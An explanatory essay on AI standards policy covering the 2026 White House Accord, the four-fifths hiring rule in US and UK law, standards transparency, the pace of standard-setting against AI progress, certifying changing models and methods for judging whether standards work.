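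On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

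The leading developers had asked for more than this. Earlier that month, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring in outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of their work and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

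These proposals would need technical standards to produce uniform results. Without them, one auditor might look only for a written safety policy while another spends a month trying to get round the model's safeguards, and both could report that a company has adequate controls. Evaluators working inside different companies could differ in the same way.

| Measure | Force | Standard it can refer to |
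| --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Law, with the new dates | EN 18286 for quality management; the rest in development |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law | No harmonised standard; a code of practice |
| New York City's hiring law | Law | The city's own formula |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed | Law, revised before it took effect | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 |
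| California's 2025 law | Law | Those the developer chooses |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None among the terms reported |

Almost everything in the last column concerns how a company manages risk. The main exception is New York City's formula, which measures what a system does. An auditor who wanted to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities could use NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, but would have to choose the tests and limits themselves.

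A national law could replace the states' differing rules with one set of requirements, which is partly why large companies favour it. But uniform requirements can be strict or weak, and Congress could achieve uniformity by overriding all the states' rules with a weak one.

### The four-fifths rule in two countries

New York City's formula comes from an American test for discrimination in hiring. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact".

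Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and the software selects 300 women and 500 men. The rates are 30 and 50 per cent:

0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

This is below 0.8, so the employer would probably have to show that its selection method is related to the job. To reach 0.8, the software would have to select 400 women.

The rule is only a rough guide. With ten applicants in each group, selecting three women and five men would also give 0.6, but this could easily be chance. The result also depends on counting the people selected rather than those rejected. If an employer accepts 90 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of another, the ratio of 0.92 passes, although the first group's risk of rejection is five times as high. The guidelines address some of this by stating that smaller differences can matter and that larger ones may not when the numbers are small. In April 2025 President Trump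 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on this kind of unintended discrimination, so the rule now matters less in practice, even in the United States.

One expert Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard that follows the four-fifths rule. Roberts and Ziosi report this claim without checking it, and it is too strong as stated.

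British law has no numerical threshold. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An employer can still calculate the ratio, and a low one would be useful evidence for a rejected applicant.

But an employer in Britain can't rely on a ratio above 0.8 as a defence. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, two women challenged a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the American test. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found the gap large and persistent enough to need justifying, and the government succeeded in justifying it. The case involved European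 equal-pay law rather than the later Equality Act.

The interviewee may have been thinking of employers who adjust their results to pass. If the software gave women a lower pass mark to reach 0.8, it would probably be treating men less favourably because of their sex. British law generally forbids this, with a narrow exception that lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group when two are equally qualified. American law has banned different pass marks by race or sex since 1991, so the two countries don't really differ on this.

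Firms can use the four-fifths calculation in both countries, but they can't treat 0.8 as the legal limit in Britain.

### Can countries share the test and keep their own limits?

The four-fifths example suggests that standards bodies and governments can divide the work. An international standard can define a selection rate, specify which applicants to count and require firms to report the size of each group. Each country can then decide how large a gap between groups' selection rates to allow. This fits the WTO agreement, which encourages common standards but lets each government choose its own level of protection.

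The same approach could work for chatbot safety. Suppose two countries accept the same test, which makes 30,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model. One country allows at most 1 dangerous answer per 1,000 attempts, and the other allows at most 1 per 10,000. A model that gives 12 dangerous answers has a rate of 1 in 2,500, so it passes in the first country and fails in the second. The developer pays for only one test, and each country can still decide for itself how much risk to allow.

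The shared test still has to be large enough to check the stricter country's limit. If a model gives no dangerous answers in *n* independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no dangerous answers, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a committee set the test at 3,000 attempts to save money, the stricter country could not use it to check the lower limit.

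Critics can fairly reply that methods also contain political choices, because someone decides what counts as a dangerous answer, which languages to test and which groups to compare. Roberts and Ziosi mention a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, that treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. On that approach, software that accurately predicts a prejudiced employer's choices might score well.

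Countries can still divide the work, but this limits what they can share. They can fairly easily agree on how to count, how many attempts to make and how to report uncertainty. Agreeing on definitions of harm will be harder, because a statement that is illegal in one country may be protected speech in another. A sensible standard would have testers report results separately for each kind of harm and each language, so that every government could use the parts relevant to its own law. The tests would cost more, but still much less than a separate set for every country.

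### Who writes the rules, and who can read them?

Harmonised standards give private committees a large part in deciding what a law means in practice. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, and she opened an inquiry in 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint said that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission hadn't ensured a balance of interests.

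Roberts and Ziosi's interviews support the worry about balance. One expert said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Others said that some companies place experts on several national committees. ISO and the IEC give each country one vote, so a company with staff in six countries may influence six votes.

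The European Commission (2025) replied to such criticism that trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies take part far more in AI standards than in other product safety standards. This is a reasonable defence, although groups that attend meetings may not have the time to change the text. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing names and minutes would take little effort and would at least let outsiders see who had argued for what.

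Readers also have to pay. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists even the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80 in Germany. A rejected job applicant who wants to know what the maker of the hiring software had to do would have to buy the document.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys such as chemistry sets. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for the standards. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It had already held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and it now reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

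The ruling covered only requests to an EU institution for documents it holds, and the court didn't decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. A person can ask the Commission for a harmonised standard, but DIN can keep selling its copies. American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that US regulations cite, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

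Standards bodies object that sales pay for their work, and that without this income they would have to charge members more, which would favour large companies even further. The objection is serious, because although the experts are mostly unpaid, the bodies still have to run votes and edit and translate texts. But it is a better argument for public funding than for charging people to read the law. The EU already pays part of the cost of European standardisation, and it could pay the rest for the fairly small number of standards it cites in legislation.

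## Can standards serve these purposes while AI changes this fast?

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. AI models change a great deal in that time, so by the time a standard is finished, the systems it covers may no longer be considered advanced.

### Development times against AI progress

METR's time horizon, the length of task AI models can complete, can be used to roughly compare the two speeds. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months, so over *m* months it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4).

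| Development time | Doublings | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 23 times | 23 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks |

The results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Over 36 months, growth would be about 5,100 times at the first rate and about 48 times at the second. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet check the longer predictions. Most of those tasks involve software, and progress in other work may be slower.

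FrontierMath Tier 4 is a second example, and it doesn't need extrapolation. Epoch AI released this set of extremely hard mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models. If a committee had begun to turn the test into an ISO standard on the day of its release, the test would have been saturated 14 months later, at least four months before the standard was published.

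Rapid change in AI matters most for standards that contain test questions, numerical limits or lists of safeguards. It hardly affects a definition of training data, or a rule that evaluators must report a margin of error. ISO and the IEC's joint AI committee has mostly chosen subjects that change slowly. When NIST counted the committee's projects in June 2024, only 3 of the 28 published ones and 4 of the 33 in progress focused on measurement.

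A committee can also start too early. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. Terminology and testing methods are ready. Shared test datasets need more work, partly because people must first agree on what to test and how. Methods for explaining a model's decisions still need basic research. NIST warns that firms will probably ignore a standard written before the science is ready, and that such a standard could hold back better methods if a government makes it compulsory.

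Late standards can still be useful because organisations keep using older technology. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, made this point in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*. He said that organisations still rely on predictive systems, which include software for scoring loan applications, but that the standards community had barely worked out how to measure even those.

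### Roberts and Ziosi's interviews

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. Some wrote standards at the traditional bodies, some worked for rival institutions such as industry consortia, and others used standards in government or business. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix to offset a bias among standards writers, who have an interest in their own organisation doing the work.

The study focused on harmful bias in large language models. To check software that ranks job applicants, an auditor can compare selection rates between groups. But a language model produces text, so its bias might appear in the jobs it gives to female characters in stories, or in worse answers to questions in Swahili. Other companies also build products on the same model, and those products can inherit its biases.

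The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, and that the main standards bodies have good procedures and strong reputations. They also described four obstacles.

Weak incentives and overlapping documents keep firms from using AI standards, and interviewees said that people also felt overwhelmed by the number of options. A firm that can choose among several documents may pick the least demanding. Interviewees thought that regulation or certification could increase adoption.

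Disagreements about values were another obstacle. Committees settle disputes on technical grounds, which works for the thickness of a plug's pins but less well for fairness, because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what is fair. Some interviewees thought committees could avoid the problem by giving technical guidance without taking an ethical position.

The ISO and IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But members from poorer countries often abstained, and small firms and civil-society groups struggled to find the time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is longer than the shortest committee schedule.

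The last obstacle was speed. Researchers had well-tested ways to reduce bias in systems that sort things into categories, but they agreed much less about language models, so committees had less to form a consensus around. Efforts to include more people also slowed the work, because some newcomers couldn't attend regularly and reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

### A division of labour

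Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. The first is for newer organisations to replace the traditional ones, as the IETF did for the internet after ISO's attempt had little success. Roberts and Ziosi rejected this because safety standards, unlike internet protocols, usually need outside pressure, and the traditional bodies already have government links and certification processes that can help supply it. The second is for standards bodies to move faster, but this could weaken the consensus that gives their documents authority, and they would probably still be slower than a consortium.

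Roberts and Ziosi preferred that standards bodies write general requirements on well-established matters and that faster institutions write the detailed specifications. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test each model for bias before release and keep the results, while MLCommons or a government institute supplied the current test. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with ISO and the IEC's AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that links with the government institutes appeared weak.

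This arrangement is sensible because people can replace a test that is no longer useful without reopening the whole standard. Its main weakness is that the important decisions may move into the more detailed document. If ISO requires "a suitable test" and a group of developers writes it, those developers largely decide how strict the requirement is. A committee could reduce this risk by requiring that the test be public, have independent reviewers and expire on a fixed date.

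The interviews are good evidence of what the obstacles are and how they arise, but they can't show how common each one is. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for variety instead of at random, so if 30 of the 50 had complained about speed, it wouldn't follow that 60 per cent of experts agree.

Roberts and Ziosi also say that their case isn't representative. Disagreements about values probably matter more for fairness than they would for a file format, and agent protocols have spread quickly without ISO. But bias is a fairly mature research topic, so speed may be a bigger problem for newer topics, such as how large groups of agents behave.

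### Specifying a product nobody fully understands

A specification normally depends on the manufacturer knowing what the product will do. An engineer can choose the strength of a container's corner posts and calculate the load they will bear, but the developer of a language model chooses the data and the training method, then runs tests to find out what the model can do. Roberts and Ziosi add that some important properties of an AI system may appear only once people use it.

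More testing helps but can't remove the problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible prompts of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. An evaluator has to test a sample, and the results are reliable only for similar prompts. Attackers look for prompts that the evaluator didn't think of.

A committee can still usefully specify test procedures, limit what a system can access, and require developers to watch for problems after release. Access limits are practical because ordinary software enforces them, and engineers know how to specify ordinary software. To help with reporting problems, ISO and the IEC have a project on a common data format for AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870, and NIST provides an editor for it. If companies describe failures in the same way, a hospital in Canada can learn from a failure at a hospital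 in Japan before the same thing happens in Canada. But incident reports come too late for the first victims, so they are a poor substitute for prevention when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Certificates for changing models

A certificate describes the model an assessor examined, but developers keep changing their models. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it was issued.

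Suppose a chatbot has a three-year certificate for its behaviour and the developer updates it every month. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of making it fail one of the original tests, and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that it still passes them all is 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, after a year. After three years the chance is 16 per cent, although the certificate would look the same as when it was issued.

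The obvious remedy is to reassess AI systems as they change, and Narayanan and colleagues recommended that US agencies set up processes for doing this and share them with each other. But if a full assessment costs £50,000, repeating it every month costs £600,000 a year. Automated benchmarks are much cheaper to repeat than weeks of work by experts who try to get round a model's safeguards.

A less demanding rule would require a new assessment only after an important change, but then somebody has to decide which changes are important. Even a new sentence in a chatbot's standing instructions can alter its answers. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.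 This works better for a tool that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what the next version will be able to do.

Some interviewees suggested certifying the organisation instead. Such a certificate goes out of date more slowly but reveals much less about the model. It seems best to use both kinds. Each model certificate would name the exact version it covers and lapse when the developer replaces that version, unless the new one passes a set of automated tests. Those tests wouldn't catch every problem, but customers would at least know that someone had checked the version they were using.

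### Do the faster routes work?

Rapid change in AI is much less of a problem for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 because their requirements concern the organisation rather than the technology. The IEEE's trial-use documents make early correction easier, but they go through the ordinary ballot, so the first edition takes as long to produce as an ordinary standard.

ISO and the IEC also have fast-track procedures, including one in which an outside organisation submits its own specification for approval as an international standard. This saves the committee most of the drafting, but national bodies still need time to vote. A twelve-week enquiry and a six-week final vote take 18 weeks, slightly longer than one four-month doubling, not counting time spent on the comments. Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny also makes it easier for companies to turn their own preferences into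 international standards. That risk is probably acceptable for a widely used file format, which many firms have already tried out, but it is greater for a safety test written by the companies that have to pass it.

NIST's "zero drafts" are an attempt to develop standards faster while still getting input from a wide range of people. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested, and writes a full draft. It then submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal. The body's committee starts with a detailed text, and people who would never join a committee have already had a chance to comment.

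NIST set up the project's web page in March 2025. The first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), appeared 16 months later, in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the public had until 16 September to comment, and NIST plans to revise the draft and then send the final version to a standards body. The second document, on testing, was still an outline at the end of July.

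Sixteen months is long enough for four doublings, and the formal process had not yet begun. If a zero draft takes 18 months to prepare and shortens a 30-month project by 12 months, the whole process would take 36 months instead of 30. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because committees often need preliminary research anyway and wider consultation may improve the text. But the pilot will save time only if the committee accepts most of the draft instead of reopening questions the public has already debated.

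The drafts' scope also shows that moving quickly can mean covering less. NIST originally considered covering the documentation of whole AI systems, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) limits the proposed scope to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The objection is strong for agents, because a model that writes a bad command does little harm in a chat window but can delete a company's files if it has access to them. The group accepted that system documentation is an emerging field and asked NIST to commit to covering it later.

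The draft on testing will provide a general framework, not specific methods. That should help it last, but evaluators will still need to get tests from somebody else. Government institutes and consortia are better placed to supply them, since they can publish a method as soon as their own experts are satisfied and replace it when it stops working. However, NIST acknowledges that guidelines and technical reports usually contain fewer firm requirements and represent a less thorough consensus.

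### Speed against breadth of consent

Broad agreement on a standard takes time, but a smaller group can leave out people who would have objected. Leaving them out matters less for a data format, which its users can change later, than for a test of dangerous AI abilities, which is meant to protect people outside the group.

A small group of experts can reasonably write and revise even safety tests quickly, as long as they publish their reasons and outsiders can challenge them. Limits on public risk take longer to agree on, but a regulator could set a temporary limit with an expiry date to protect the public during a three-year negotiation.

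Consulting more people doesn't necessarily give them influence. Some of the civil-society experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought that commenting on drafts was no substitute for full participation. Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants and better training for participants, and citation-like credit for academics. These modest measures might also save time, since a group that can afford to attend every meeting has less reason to reopen old questions.

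Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies at the time of the interviews. They had no history of taking part and little incentive to learn the procedures, because their models worked without international standards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has changed, because the bodies publish so little about who writes their drafts.

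The developers have been more visible elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found the Agentic AI Foundation, and CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced AI (CAISI in its earlier documents), has been making voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for national security risks before release. This fits the interviewees' account that AI companies preferred faster institutions, but it isn't evidence that they now do more of the work at ISO.

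### How would anyone know that a standard had worked?

According to NIST, most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after finishing them, though many would like to. They may count sales or downloads, but a company can download a standard and ignore it, while twenty engineers can work from one copy. One exception is a NIST study which estimated that the development of its Advanced Encryption Standard was worth $250 billion to the economy over 20 years.

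In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) proposes a more systematic method. An evaluator first writes down how the standard is supposed to work, from inputs such as experts' time, through drafting, publication and adoption, to goals such as fewer failures. To measure adoption, Lane suggests surveying potential users, comparing companies' published documents with the standard's requirements, and counting downloads and citations.

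The evaluator must then estimate what would have happened without the standard. Suppose that harmful errors per 10,000 answers fall from 40 to 20 at firms that adopt a standard, and from 50 to 38 at firms that don't. The adopters improved by 20, but the others improved by 12 without the standard, perhaps because everyone bought better models. The estimated effect is

(40 − 20) − (50 − 38) = 8.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It is especially important for AI because models keep improving, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make even a useless standard look successful.

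The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. Lane warns that firms that volunteer may differ from the rest, a selection problem that also affects the evidence on ISO 9001. If the adopters in this example had larger safety teams and would have improved by 18 anyway, the true effect would be 2.

Overlapping standards are also hard to evaluate separately. If every firm that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 also follows NIST's risk management framework, comparing those firms with others can't show which document helped, so the evaluator needs some firms that use only one of the two. Measures may also mean different things in different industries, since an error in ranking job applicants isn't comparable to an error in guiding a tractor.

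Lane acknowledges that there may sometimes be too few cases for a full evaluation. This is a serious problem for advanced AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. Suppose there are six, a lottery chooses three to adopt a standard, and all three then improve more than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if the standard did nothing, this result would occur one time in 20. Researchers often treat that as the borderline for taking a result seriously, and a trial this small could not produce stronger evidence. The many smaller firms that build products on these models would make a better sample, but a trial on them wouldn't show whether a standard made the models themselves safer.

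An evaluation could also take too long. Lane cites agricultural research, where investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. An AI standard would probably go through several editions in that time. Lane thinks useful results may come sooner for AI because the field moves quickly, but nobody has yet applied this method to AI standards or, by her account, to standards of any kind.

Some bodies have made simpler checks. Lane's earlier draft cites LEED, a standard for environmentally friendly buildings from the US Green Building Council. In 2016 the council judged LEED against its original aim of transforming the market and found it had reached only 1 per cent of American buildings. LEED also described a building's performance at a single moment, so the council built a platform to track it continuously.

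An AI standards body could do something similar at fairly low cost. Before publishing a standard, it could state which failures it hopes to reduce and how many firms it expects to adopt the standard, and start collecting data on both. If few firms adopted it, the body could survey them to find out whether the text was too complicated or came too late.
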